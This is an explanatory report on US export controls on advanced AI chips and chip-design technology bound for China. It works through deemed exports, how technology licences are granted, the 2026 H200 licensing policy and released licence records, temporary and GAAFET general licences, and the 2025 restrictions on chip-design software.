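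When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the chip restriction in October 2022, ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China while it assessed the rule. A year later, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the controls. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe the purpose as preventing American support for advanced Chinese chipmaking "while avoiding unintended impacts". The revised rule exempts people who work for a company headquartered in the United States or in a country in the more trusted groups A:5 and A:6, unless a company from China, Macau or another D:5 country owns a majority of their employer. Americans at ASML are therefore exempt, because the Netherlands is in A:5, but the exemption doesn't cover Americans who work for a Chinese chipmaker or advise one as freelancers.

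The exemption protects only individuals, and only from this restriction. If the information the ASML engineer passes on is itself subject to the EAR, the ordinary licence requirements still apply.

The definition of "U.S. person" includes green card holders, companies organised under U.S. law and anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese citizen on a work visa in California therefore counts as a foreign person when her colleagues share technology with her, but as a U.S. person when she helps a factory in China.

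### Five cases

An engineer in Shanghai might work for the local office of an American company that is designing a 3A090 chip. If she logs in to a server in California and opens a design file for the chip, its contents travel to her screen in China. That is an actual export, so the exclusion for deemed exports does not apply. The company needs a licence if the file contains "required" technology, even though the file never leaves the server. A secure connection does not change this, because she reads the file in China in unencrypted form.

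The answer changes if the server gives her only computing power, so that she runs her own program and gets back her own results. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that someone who provides computing capacity is not shipping or transmitting any item to the user. The law firm describes the November 2026 rule as a significant exception to that advice. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it provides total processing performance of more than 12 million to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country. At 15,832 each, 758 H100 chips exceed that limit. Our engineer's login would almost certainly fall outside the new rule, because the server is in California and her employer is American. But if her results include, say, a fault report that the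 server generated from the company's confidential design, they may be controlled technology, in which case she is again receiving an export.

Next, a Chinese national joins the company's design team in California. If she has a green card, there is no deemed export. If she is on a work visa and her most recent citizenship or permanent residency is Chinese, every release of controlled technology to her is a deemed export to China. Under paragraph (a)(6)(iv), the company needs no licence for technology controlled only because the chip falls under 3A090. It may need one for technology under 3E002 or for gate-all-around transistors, so it must check whether she will see any. The company can therefore probably let her start on much of the AI chip's design at once, but should keep her out of some folders until it has classified their contents.

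Her location can change the result. If she visits her family in Shanghai and joins a design review by video, the company is exporting technology to China, and the exclusion no longer applies. If she later leaves the company, moves home and explains the unpublished design to a new employer, she needs the licence herself, though BIS is unlikely to find out.

The third case is an engineering sample that goes to a board maker in Shenzhen. Like any 3A090 chip, the sample needs a hardware licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) still reviews applications for unreleased designs under a presumption of denial. Sending the sample to a Chinese board maker's factory in Vietnam would also require a licence, because BIS requires one for exports of advanced chips to entities headquartered in a D:5 country such as China, wherever they are.

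The board maker will also want documents, and the company has to sort them by whether they are "peculiarly responsible" for the chip's computing speed. A drawing of the package's outer dimensions, or a list of which pin carries which signal, is necessary for building a board but probably doesn't meet that test. A description of how the processing units share data may meet it.

In the fourth case, a Chinese chip firm emails an engineer in Texas to ask why its processor gives wrong results when many units run at once. If she replies with a chapter from a public textbook, the information is published and she needs no licence. If she explains an unpublished technique from her own employer's AI chips, and the technique is "required" for a chip above the 3A090 limits, her reply is an export of 3E001 technology. The control depends on the performance of the chip that the technology helps to develop,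 even if the Chinese firm designed that chip itself.

If the Chinese firm's processor is well below the limits, she can often answer without a licence, unless the firm is on the Entity List. For listed organisations, BIS can require a licence for anything subject to the EAR, including ordinary unpublished advice, and it added several Chinese AI chip designers to the list in October 2023. The support rule becomes relevant when the information is not subject to the EAR, for example if she has moved to Munich and answers with know-how that a German company developed without U.S. technology. If the German company employs her, and no D:5 company controls it, she is exempt from the chip restriction. If she is a freelancer, she has to ask where the processor is made. She would probably need a licence to send a layout correction if she knows it is for production in a Chinese building that makes advanced-node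 chips.

Sending a customer in China only an operating manual for an AI chip requires no technology licence under 3E001, because the manual is information for use. If the manual is on a public website, it is outside the EAR altogether. But an appendix that explains how the designers achieved the chip's speed would be development technology, even in an operating manual.

Sending a customer a manual that is not public could still create a problem if the customer is on the Entity List or the chip was exported illegally. A general prohibition in the EAR bars anyone from servicing an item subject to the regulations while knowing that it was exported illegally. A support engineer who sends a confidential manual to help a customer run smuggled H100s may break the law, even though she could lawfully have sent the same manual to the owner of a licensed chip.

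## How does the Commerce Department grant a technology licence, and on what conditions?

A company applies for a technology licence through the same online system it would use for a licence to ship chips, and the same departments review both. BIS licenses goods up to a stated quantity and value but sets neither limit for technology, so the reviewers depend on the applicant's written account of what it will share, with whom and for what purpose. If they approve the application, the licence covers only what that account describes.

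Suppose the imaginary data-centre processor described earlier, with a TPP of about 6,554, comes back from the foundry with a fault, and the company wants a partner's engineers in Shanghai to help find it. The company needs a hardware licence for the sample and a technology licence for the controlled parts of what it tells the engineers, which here would include an explanation of how the processing units exchange data.

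### What the applicant has to explain

If the company isn't sure how the EAR treat its documents, it can ask BIS to classify them, which should take 14 days. It can also ask whether BIS would be likely to grant a licence, which should take 30 days. A favourable answer does not commit BIS to issuing the licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applications (classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation*, part 748 of the EAR. Only a person in the United States can apply to export from there. But if the company's Israeli office already has the documents and wants to forward them to Shanghai, that office can apply for a reexport licence itself.

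The application form for a technology licence is short. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Unique Application and Submission Requirements*, a supplement to part 748, the applicant writes "Technology" in the box for special purposes, leaves the quantity blank, and adds a general phrase such as "blueprints" or "manuals". An applicant for a licence to export AI chips has to attach a purchase order or a similar contract, and BIS generally licenses no more chips than the customer has ordered.

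The main part of a technology licence application is a letter of explanation, in which the company must identify all the parties, give the exact location of the project, and state what type of technology it will send, in what form, and what the recipients will use it for. The company must also state whether comparable foreign technology is available. For example, it might argue that its partner could get the same debugging help from a European firm.

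The letter must also set out the "technical scope", the closest equivalent to a quantity in a technology application. BIS asks for the process, product, size and output capacity of whatever the recipient will produce with the technology, or for another description that "delineates, defines, and limits the data". Size and output capacity suit a factory process licensed to a foreign manufacturer but not a search for a fault in a prototype, so the chip company has to write its own limits.

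The company could propose a narrow scope, such as "reports and test patterns for faults in the memory interface of the first version of the chip", or a broad one, such as "technical assistance with validation". Under the broad scope, the Shanghai engineers could learn much of the architecture without anyone exceeding the licence. Reviewers therefore have reason to prefer the narrow scope, but engineers looking for a fault don't know in advance where it is. If it is in the arithmetic units, the company needs a replacement licence before it can continue.

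The list of required contents does not include safeguards. BIS asks for much more when the technology concerns nuclear propulsion for ships: the name and title of everyone who will disclose anything, start and end dates, a proposed timetable of reports, and the steps the applicant will take to stop its staff from revealing naval technology. An applicant with a chip project can offer the same details and probably should. When BIS reviews exports to China of items controlled for national security, it considers, among other factors, whether the parties can handle and store them securely.

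BIS also requires less paperwork from China for technology than for some goods. For these goods, which include any computer that needs a licence, the applicant must normally obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. Applications for software or technology are exempt, although BIS can demand a supporting document in any particular case. An exporter would therefore normally need the statement to send a server containing the finished processor, but not to send the processor's design files.

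Applicants must disclose the names and addresses of all parties to the transaction. BIS defines these parties as the purchaser, the consignees and the end user, so a shareholder in a joint venture may not be among them. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act partly addresses this gap. When someone applies on behalf of a joint venture or joint development agreement, it lets the Commerce Secretary require the applicant to name any foreign person with a significant ownership interest in a foreign participant. This power covers only technologies that the government has identified under that section as emerging or foundational. For other technologies, BIS can still ask about ownership, and for AI chips it has to, because its review policy depends on where the recipient's ultimate parent company has its headquarters.

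The company remains bound by the answers in its application after BIS grants the licence. If the Shanghai partner materially changes the project, the company must tell BIS promptly. BIS does not accept applications for exports that have already happened, so if an engineer has already explained the architecture by phone, the company can only write to the enforcement office to explain why it had no licence.

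### Ninety days

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial*, part 750 of the Export Administration Regulations, gives the bureau 90 days to decide a licence application or refer it to the President. The procedure dates from Executive Order 12981, which President Clinton signed in December 1995. The Departments of Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Energy is mainly concerned with nuclear items, while Defense and State are both concerned with regional stability, which is the basis of the control on AI-chip technology.

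If the departments disagree and every one of them uses all its time, the stages add up exactly to the limit.

| Stage | Days allowed | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| BIS checks the application and refers it to the other departments | 9 | 9 |
| Departments recommend approval, conditions or refusal | 30 | 39 |
| Chair of the Operating Committee decides | 14 | 53 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 58 |
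| Advisory Committee on Export Policy votes | 11 | 69 |
| A department may appeal | 5 | 74 |
| Export Administration Review Board votes | 11 | 85 |
| A department may appeal to the President | 5 | 90 |

A department that wants to stop the Shanghai project has to object within its 30 days and cite a legal basis. If it does not, BIS treats it as having no objection. The chair of the Operating Committee hears the departments' recommendations, and the company can put its own case in person. The first appeal after that needs a written request from a Senate-confirmed official, and the next needs a request from the head of the department. A Pentagon engineer who doubts one set of fault reports would therefore have to persuade the Secretary of Defense to take the objection to the review board. Disputes at that level are more likely to be about policy towards China than about one company's documents.

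A decision can take longer than 90 days, because BIS does not count the time the applicant spends answering questions or considering proposed conditions, or the time U.S. officials spend on a pre-licence check to establish who the recipient is and whether it is reliable. For a technology licence, negotiating conditions could take up much of the process, since the parties may have to agree on wording, whereas an exporter of chips would agree on a number. The committee stage can also overrun. In part 750, BIS allows the chair 14 days, but on its page *Operating Committee (OC)* it describes 14 days as the average.

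BIS also has fewer people to do the work. Tom's Hardware's *US export control agency has lost nearly a fifth of its licensing staff* linked processing delays at BIS to Nvidia's lack of H200 sales in China months after the White House had cleared them. BIS had approved many licences for those chips by May, so the delays can't be the whole explanation. But a small staff also slows technology applications, which take more reading.

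When BIS intends to refuse a licence, it must notify the applicant within five days of the decision, giving the legal grounds and any changes that would lead it to reconsider. The applicant has 20 days to respond. Unless BIS reverses its decision, the refusal becomes final 45 days after the notice, and the applicant then has 45 days to appeal. By then, a company with a faulty prototype would probably have found another way to test it.

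Applicants can ask for emergency processing, but an emergency licence expires no later than the end of the month after it is issued. One of the permissions Nvidia received with its H100 authorisation lasted a year, so BIS probably didn't issue it as an emergency licence.

### "Is informed" letters

A company usually learns that it needs a licence by reading the control list, but BIS can also notify the company directly, as it did with Nvidia in 2022. Several sections of part 744 of the EAR, which covers forbidden users and uses, allow this when BIS sees an unacceptable risk that particular exports will reach a military user, for example. BIS can give the notice orally but must then confirm it in writing within two working days.

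The company can still apply for a licence in the way described above, and BIS reviews the application under the policy for the risk named in the letter. In the meantime the company has to stop the activity the letter covers, while a competitor with a similar product can continue until it receives its own letter or BIS issues a general rule.

The public knows that Nvidia's letter covered technology as well as goods because Nvidia disclosed this to its shareholders. A private company that received a letter about its design work in Shanghai wouldn't have that reason to disclose it, so outsiders can't tell how often BIS has used these letters for technology.

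### What the conditions can and can't control

Unless a condition narrows it, a licence covers the items, end uses and parties described in the application and the letter of explanation. BIS can add conditions, which the licensee must pass on in writing to the parties they bind. If the licence requires it, the licensee must also get a written acknowledgement. BIS does not publish the conditions on individual licences, but the EAR and its general advice to exporters show the kinds of conditions it can impose.

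A technology licence names the organisation that may receive the information and the facilities where it may receive it. It also covers the organisation's foreign employees at those facilities, as long as they are permanent, regular staff and no other rule bars them. If the recipient were a packaging company in Malaysia, its Chinese engineers there could therefore read the drawings unless BIS had added a condition excluding them. Officials can check the organisation before they issue the licence, and if a foreign government prevents this check, BIS takes that into account. Officials can also visit after issuing the licence, but they can learn little from a visit about who joined a video call months earlier.

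BIS can limit the licence to certain documents, or forbid a subject such as the design of the arithmetic units. The licensee must keep records, normally for five years, so an investigator can compare the files it sent with the files it was allowed to send. Investigators can check meetings this way only if the licence requires someone to take notes.

A technology control plan is a company's written account of how it will keep controlled information from unauthorised people. Satellite exporters need one, approved by the Defense Department, before a launch in most countries outside NATO, and must also arrange for the department to monitor the launch. The EAR do not generally require a plan for chips, but BIS can make one a condition of a licence. In its advice on deemed exports, BIS recommends that a plan cover management commitment, physical and computer security, staff screening, training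 and self-assessment. An inspector can check most of these by looking at badges and access logs, but officials told the GAO in 2002 that staff did not regularly visit companies to do so.

**Reporting.** BIS can require the licensee to report what it has disclosed, as it does for ship propulsion. BIS can compare these reports with the application, but the licensee writes them, and an engineer who disclosed too much in a meeting may not notice or admit it.

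An exporter sending technology under national security controls to a friendlier country normally has to get a letter from the recipient promising not to send the technology, or its direct product, to a group of countries that includes China. BIS does not ask for this letter when the recipient is in China. In that case, the licence conditions and the ordinary rule that such a transfer needs its own licence bar the recipient from passing the information to another Chinese firm. Parties that the licence lists by name and location may share with each other unless a condition forbids it. BIS would find a breach only if it had an informant, an intercepted message, or a product that looked suspiciously like the licensed design.

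All of these conditions work better before the information moves than after. BIS can revoke a licence without notice and order a carrier to unload or return a shipment already on its way. For technology, revocation stops further file transfers and meetings, and a condition can require the partner to delete its copies, but the engineers in Shanghai still know why the processing units failed.

If the applicant lied, the licence is void from the day BIS issued it. Every disclosure under it then becomes an unlicensed export, for which the government can punish the American company. Exporters therefore have a strong reason to be accurate, but the recipient has a much weaker one, particularly if it sells nothing in the United States and buys little there.

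A licence generally lasts four years, which is long enough to design a chip from scratch, and BIS is usually willing to extend it for a project that needs more time. When the licence expires, the company must stop sharing the technology, but nothing in part 750 requires the partner to stop using what it has learned. The conditions on past exports lapse if BIS later drops the licence requirement for the item, although the item remains subject to the EAR. Advanced technology tends to become ordinary, so this may matter more for a design method than for chips, which wear out.

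### The January 2026 rule, read for technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has one detailed, recent licensing policy for China, and it covers finished chips. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200. *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (BIS, 2026) announced the rule that followed in January. The rule replaced a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve, with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

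The certifications go beyond the volume cap, the American test laboratory and the customer screening described earlier. The exporter must also show that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. It must describe the physical security at the buyer's site and list remote users in China and seven other countries. If the buyer rents out computing power, the exporter must verify that the buyer will not give models trained on the chips to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees. BIS may disqualify the laboratory at any time.

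Hardly any of this would make sense for a design file. Sending a drawing does not divert foundry capacity, and a drawing has no memory bandwidth for a laboratory to measure. The regulatory text confirms that BIS did not mean to include technology. Case-by-case review applies only to "exports of commodities", and the next sentence places "all other applications" for China under a presumption of denial. The regulatory paragraph as a whole covers every item in the main licence requirement for advanced chips, including 3E001 technology, so BIS did not overlook technology.

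The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the rule limits it to chips already on sale in the United States, and *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China* (2026), a client note from the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, interprets the rule the same way. The amended regulation does not state that condition explicitly, but it caps exports at half the exporter's American shipments of the same product, measured in total TPP. A new design has no American shipments, so its cap is zero, and an engineering sample fails under either condition.

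The two versions could lead to different results for a chip that stays below both limits and goes on sale in, say, September 2026. Its maker could meet the cap by selling in the United States first, so the regulation seems to allow case-by-case review, while the summary rules it out. BIS can refuse the licence either way, so a company would be unwise to rely on the difference.

The cap also blocks a strategy Nvidia used in 2022, when it made the A800 for Chinese customers. A weakened chip that only Chinese customers want would have no American sales to count under the cap. A company therefore gains nothing under this policy by developing a special product for China, unless the product is weak enough to fall outside the controls.

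The licensing rules are harder to apply to a bare, unpackaged H200 die. It is an article, and therefore a commodity, but BIS offers case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to end users in China or Macau. BIS defines an end user as the person abroad who "ultimately uses" the item, and a Chinese OSAT that packages dies and sends them back uses them only in a loose sense. Dies shipped directly from a foundry in Taiwan to the OSAT are not exports from the United States at all. JD Supra's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, another legal commentary, notes that even finished chips from a foreign factory must first enter the United States to qualify. The government can then charge the 25% import duty that Tom's Hardware describes as part of the arrangement.

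As the regulation stood in January 2026, then, the answer for China depended heavily on what the company wanted to send:

| Export | Review policy |
|---|---|
| Chip already on sale in the U.S., below both limits, sent from the U.S. to a Chinese user with every certification | Case by case |
| The same chip sent directly from a factory in Taiwan | Presumption of denial |
| Sample of an unreleased chip covered by 3A090 | Presumption of denial |
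| Technology to develop or produce a 3A090 chip | Presumption of denial |
| Technology for gate-all-around transistors | Presumption of denial |
| Other technology under national security controls, for a civilian user and use | General policy of approval |

The last row shows that BIS reviews many older kinds of chip technology for China without presuming denial. It weighs the military risk, the record of the parties and the Chinese government's policies on diverting civilian goods to the army. If one application falls under several policies, the strictest generally applies. A sensible applicant would therefore request ordinary circuit know-how separately from AI-chip technology, because an application combining them is likely to be refused.

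BIS can still approve an application that faces a presumption of denial, and accepting BIS's conditions is one way for an applicant to overcome that presumption. Only the licence records could show how often that happens for technology.

### What the November 2026 records contain

Under part 748, BIS may not publish information about licence applications without the approval of the Commerce Secretary or the Under Secretary who runs the agency. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to release some of this information. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the history of that law.

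Companies had asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China. BIS had approved 879,868, about 26% of the request, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report and so a weak source, attributes the total to a BIS summary of May 11, 2026, that covers 21 applications. That would be an average of about 42,000 chips per application.

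The records also show that BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. All four buyers are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. In Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*, Chris McGuire, a former U.S. official, called that share "astonishing" and questioned whether the Commerce Department had seriously reviewed the security risks.

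The criticism has some force, but Inquisitr notes that some of the buyers were added to the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences. The January rule excludes "military end users" as the EAR defines them, and that definition is separate from the Pentagon's list. The Commerce Department says it followed the rule, including its added security requirements. The committee also accuses Nvidia of asking to use possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries, but its statement does not name them.

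An approval does not show that a chip reached China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped". Outlook India reports that Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce official, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that its licences came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. It did not describe the conditions.

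The released figures concern goods. The committee describes the documents as information on Nvidia's and AMD's AI chip licences and counts everything in chips, and none of the press reports cited here mentions a technology licence. BIS may still have granted technology licences to the same buyers in the same months. Such licences have no quantity, so they would not add to the total of 879,868 chips.

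There is no comparable public record of the applicants, recipients, technical scope or conditions of technology licences to China. The only recent forecast of applications is also about chips. BIS expected the January rule to bring in about 100 more a year.

A simple count of technology licences would be hard to interpret in any case, because one licence might cover a single fault report and another a four-year joint design programme. For chips, by contrast, BIS could add up the computing power it approved, which comes to nearly 14 billion TPP at the H200's 15,832 per chip.

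## What happens to chip work already under way when the rules change?

A data-centre processor can take two years to go from the first architecture documents to a working sample, but BIS can impose a licence requirement in a day. A project that needed no licence at the start may therefore need one halfway through, after the company has hired engineers, booked time at a foundry and promised chips to customers.

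The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its first general rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The controls on chipmaking equipment took effect that day, the restrictions on U.S. persons on October 12, and the controls on advanced chips and their technology on October 21. Companies complained about the short notice, and one wrote that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on the rule. BIS replied in 2023 that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. It agreed that notice reduces confusion, and gave companies 30 days before most of its 2023 changes took effect.

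The stockpiling argument is even stronger for technology, because a design team can send its files abroad in an afternoon, while a chipmaker needs months to order, ship and install a machine. If BIS announced a technology control six months ahead, every company with a Chinese partner would have a reason to share as much as possible before the deadline. BIS has therefore tended to start controls quickly and make separate allowances for some work in progress.

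The simplest allowance is for goods in transit. The savings clause in the Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule let a shipment that was on a dock or aboard a carrier on October 7 continue under the old rules until November 7. The clause did not help a team that was sharing a design in stages. If the team had sent half its controlled files to a partner in China by October 21, it needed new authorisation to send the rest.

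Owners of finished chips also fared better than developers of unfinished ones. A Chinese company that had lawfully imported an advanced chip could generally still receive replacement parts and software updates under existing licence exceptions, but no exception let a company keep sharing the design of a chip still in development.

Hardware already in China was also subject to the new rules. BIS counts handing an item to another company for repair, storage or destruction as an in-country transfer. If a prototype board was at a factory in Shenzhen when the controls took effect, the factory could not send it to a repair shop across town without authorisation. By BIS's reasoning, a technician from the shop could work on the board at the factory, as long as the factory kept possession and control of it.

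### Assembly and testing for customers elsewhere

BIS made a larger allowance through a temporary general licence, which began on October 21, 2022, the day the chip controls took effect, and ended on April 7, 2023. It was meant to avoid disrupting supply chains for products whose final customers were outside China. Companies that met its terms could send advanced chips, with the related software and technology, to China for "integration, assembly (mounting), inspection, testing, quality assurance, and distribution", but not to end users there.

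Apart from distribution, these activities all come from the EAR's definition of "production". BIS left out two other activities in that definition, product engineering and manufacture. It also left out design, layout and almost everything else in the definition of "development", although a company could have argued that "testing" included the testing of prototypes. An American chip company could therefore use the licence to send boards and test specifications to a factory in Shenzhen, but the licence did not cover its own engineers in Shanghai drawing the layout of its next processor.

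The licence covered new work as well as work in progress, because BIS allowed companies to "continue or engage in" the listed activities. A company that had never tested chips in China could have started in January 2023. This suggests that BIS mainly wanted to keep factories running while companies found alternatives.

BIS limited the licence to companies with headquarters outside Country Groups D:1, D:5 and E. It is not entirely clear whether this limit applied to the sender, the recipient in China, or both. But the sender had to keep a record of where the recipient had its headquarters, which suggests that the location of the recipient's headquarters mattered. If so, Nvidia could have used the licence to send H100s to be mounted on circuit boards at the Chinese factories of Taiwan's Hon Hai, but not at those of China's BYD.

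The sender also had to record the recipient's name and full address before each transfer. The sender did not have to apply to BIS, notify it beforehand or report to it afterwards. BIS could ask to see the records, but otherwise had no list of the factories receiving controlled chips and test specifications.

Once the licence expired, companies needed individual licences for the same work, and it was hard to tell how BIS would decide. Under the October rule, BIS would apply its new policy for advanced chips, which presumed denial except for chipmaking items going to foreign-owned sites in China, which it would review case by case. But according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS to Issue More China Chip Controls FAQs 'as Soon as Possible'* (2023), Thea Kendler, the Commerce official in charge of export administration, said at a conference in January that BIS would review applications case by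 case after the expiry. Companies deciding where to test their chips that summer had to choose between relying on the rule's text and relying on her more encouraging answer.

BIS had also given some companies individual permission to continue. One question in BIS's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) mentions reports that multinational companies operating in China had received one-year authorisations, and that other authorisations covered companies' supply chains. BIS confirmed only that it had issued authorisations in limited circumstances to allow continued operations. It told suppliers to get a copy from the company that held the authorisation and to check with that company whether a particular sale met its terms. A supplier that relied on press reports of a customer's exemption could have broken the law.

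### The second temporary licence

The first licence expired on schedule, as Mondaq's *Update for the New BIS Semiconductor Export Restrictions* noted at the time. BIS replaced it only in the October 2023 rules, and the replacement for advanced chips took effect on November 17. For more than seven months, a company that wanted to test controlled chips in China for customers elsewhere needed another authorisation.

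The 2023 rules also extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to many countries besides China, which would have disrupted assembly and testing in many more places without a new general licence. BIS's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 736* (February 2025 copy) sets out that licence's terms. The permitted activities are the same as in 2022, so design work in China is still excluded, but BIS changed who could use the licence and for which customers.

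The new text states explicitly that the company doing the work may be located in a D:5 country such as China, but neither it nor its ultimate parent may be headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau. The 2022 records requirement only implied this. The new text also lets a packaging company from a D:1 country that is not in D:5 qualify for the second licence, though it could not use the first.

In 2022 the final customer only had to be outside China, so a company could apparently test chips in Shenzhen and deliver them to a Chinese cloud company's data centre in Singapore. The 2023 licence excludes any customer with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the customer is located. In the same rule, BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying controlled chips through foreign subsidiaries, which probably explains the change. BIS also barred use of the licence to develop or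 produce a controlled item at the direction of a Chinese company.

The October 2023 package included another temporary licence, for less sensitive parts of chipmaking equipment. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2023), one temporary licence took effect on October 25, ahead of the rest of the package. This was presumably the equipment licence, since the chip licence started on November 17. *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), by the law firm Covington, describes a licence for companies headquartered in the United States or in an A:5 or A:6 country.

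The equipment licence allows more than the chip licence. It covers "developing" as well as "producing", and its conditions concern the company that orders the work. A Chinese machine shop can receive controlled drawings and develop a valve for an American toolmaker, as long as the American company directs the work and the drawings cover items on BIS's list of less restricted equipment. The chip licence does not allow a Chinese packaging company to receive an American AI chip for testing, even if the American company directs every step. BIS seems to have accepted some transfer of development knowledge to Chinese suppliers where it considered the technology less important.

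BIS set different end dates for different products. The authority for advanced chips and their technology was due to expire on December 31, 2025, while the authority for high-bandwidth memory and the equipment licence both last until December 31, 2026. Unless BIS extended the earlier date, a foreign-owned packaging plant in China could still receive memory stacks under the general licence in 2026, but not the controlled processors that sit beside them.

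Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions no extension, although it covers only selected developments. It also describes a January 2025 rule that created lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies. Some designers can have approved status temporarily. The lists may help a company that packages chips in a third country, but they do not replace permission to test controlled chips in China.

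### Work that began before a date

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put its September 2024 control on technology for gate-all-around transistors under a new entry, 3E905. BIS said in 2022 that these transistors let chips run 50% faster than older "bulk" designs and make them resistant to radiation, which is useful in satellites. According to *Classification Details*, an unofficial copy of the entry, 3E905 covers only process technology, meaning the know-how for building these transistors in a wafer factory, and not a chip's layout file or design software. The control therefore mainly affects companies that run or develop advanced factories, such as Intel, TSMC and Samsung. It only indirectly affects companies such as Nvidia, which design chips for others to make.

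The rule took effect on September 6, 2024. BIS (2024) gave exporters of some quantum-computing items to certain countries until November 5 to comply, but generally required everyone else to comply at once. For gate-all-around technology, BIS relied on a general licence, which it said was meant to support U.S. technology leadership. This licence depends on what a company was doing, or whom it employed, on September 6, whereas earlier temporary licences listed kinds of work, such as testing, regardless of when the work began.

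The first part of the general licence, which covers partnerships, allows a company to send 3E905 technology to an end user in an A:5 or A:6 country, such as South Korea or Taiwan, to develop or produce chips, if that work had begun by September 6. An American equipment maker and a Korean chipmaker that began a joint project in August 2024 could therefore continue it without an application. They would need some other authorisation for a new project started in October. A partnership with a factory in China does not qualify, even if it had been running for years.

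The second part lets a company release the technology to foreign employees and contractors whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in a D:1 or D:5 country, if they already worked for the company on September 6. The permission includes "future advancements or versions of the same 'technology'". A Chinese engineer who joined an American chipmaker's process team in July 2024 can keep working on later generations of the process, while a Chinese colleague who joined that November may need an individual licence to read the same documents. BIS notes that the employee may be newly hired, which presumably means hired shortly before the cut-off.

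The staff licence expressly covers later versions of the technology, but the partnership licence does not, which could matter for a long project. Suppose the Korean and American companies finish their first process in 2025 and begin an improved version with smaller dimensions. They could argue that the improved version is part of the same development, but BIS could regard it as a new project that began after the cut-off. The general licence also refers to development "or" production that had begun by September 6, which raises the question of whether a company still developing a process on that date could go on to production without applying again.

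Companies cannot use either part of the general licence for a development or production project if a company headquartered in a D:1 or D:5 country directs the project and it concerns an advanced computing item that BIS lists. They also cannot use the licence when a party is on the Entity List. The general licence has no end date, unlike the temporary licences for assembly and testing.

In return for the licence, BIS requires a company to file an annual report on the transfers it makes under either part, as set out in BIS's *Reporting on GAAFET General License*. If the company uses the staff licence, it must also tell BIS when a covered foreign employee resigns or is dismissed. Employees who leave take their knowledge of the technology with them, and the employer can no longer supervise how they use it. BIS can use the report to decide whom to watch, but it has no obvious way of checking what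 a former employee tells a new employer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA 2024), whose members include American and foreign chipmakers, asked BIS to clarify several of these reporting requirements, including the reports on departing employees. BIS had published the rule without first proposing it, so SIA made this request after the rule had taken effect. Companies were already collecting information for the reports while asking BIS what to include.

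### Forty days without new design software

In May 2025 BIS restricted work in progress without issuing a general licence to soften the effect. It sent "is informed" letters to the main suppliers of electronic design automation (EDA) software, which engineers use to design chips. Cadence and Synopsys, both American, and Siemens EDA, owned by Germany's Siemens, supply most of the world's advanced EDA software.

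Cadence told investors that its letter of May 23 required a licence for software and technology under ECCNs 3D991 and 3E991 when a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Synopsys received its letter on May 29 and suspended its financial forecasts. BIS controls these two entries only for anti-terrorism reasons, which do not apply to China, so until then suppliers could usually sell the software to ordinary Chinese chip companies without a licence. Under the letters, all Chinese customers lost access, whether they were designing chips for washing machines or AI processors.

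On July 2 BIS told the suppliers that the requirement no longer applied. It had lasted 40 days for Cadence and 34 for Synopsys. The withdrawal followed trade talks in which China had agreed to ease its own restrictions on exports of rare earths, minerals used in magnets and electronics. Miller & Chevalier write that during 2025 and early 2026 the U.S. government increasingly used export controls as a foreign policy tool rather than mainly for national security. The firm does not discuss the letters, but they fit that description.

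A Chinese design team's losses depended on the stage of its project and the terms of its software contract. Engineers use EDA programs to simulate a chip's logic, convert it into a physical layout, and check the layout against the foundry's rules before tape-out. Customers often rent the programs for a fixed period, and the software runs only with a valid key. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security had clarified that a key has the same export classification as the software it unlocks, even if it only renews an existing customer's access. After the letters arrived, a supplier therefore needed a licence to send a renewal key to China.

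A team whose key was valid until 2026 could probably keep using the programs on its own computers, because the letters restricted what the suppliers could export. It would still have lost new software, updates and much of its technical support. Reuters reported that Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services in order to comply.

A team whose key expired in June was in more trouble. Suppose its key for the layout-checking program expired on June 10 and it had planned to tape out on June 20. It could not responsibly send the foundry an unchecked layout, because a mistake in a set of masks for an advanced chip can cost millions of dollars. If it then missed its place in the foundry's schedule, the chip could have been delayed by much more than 40 days. A team at the start of a three-year project might have lost almost nothing.

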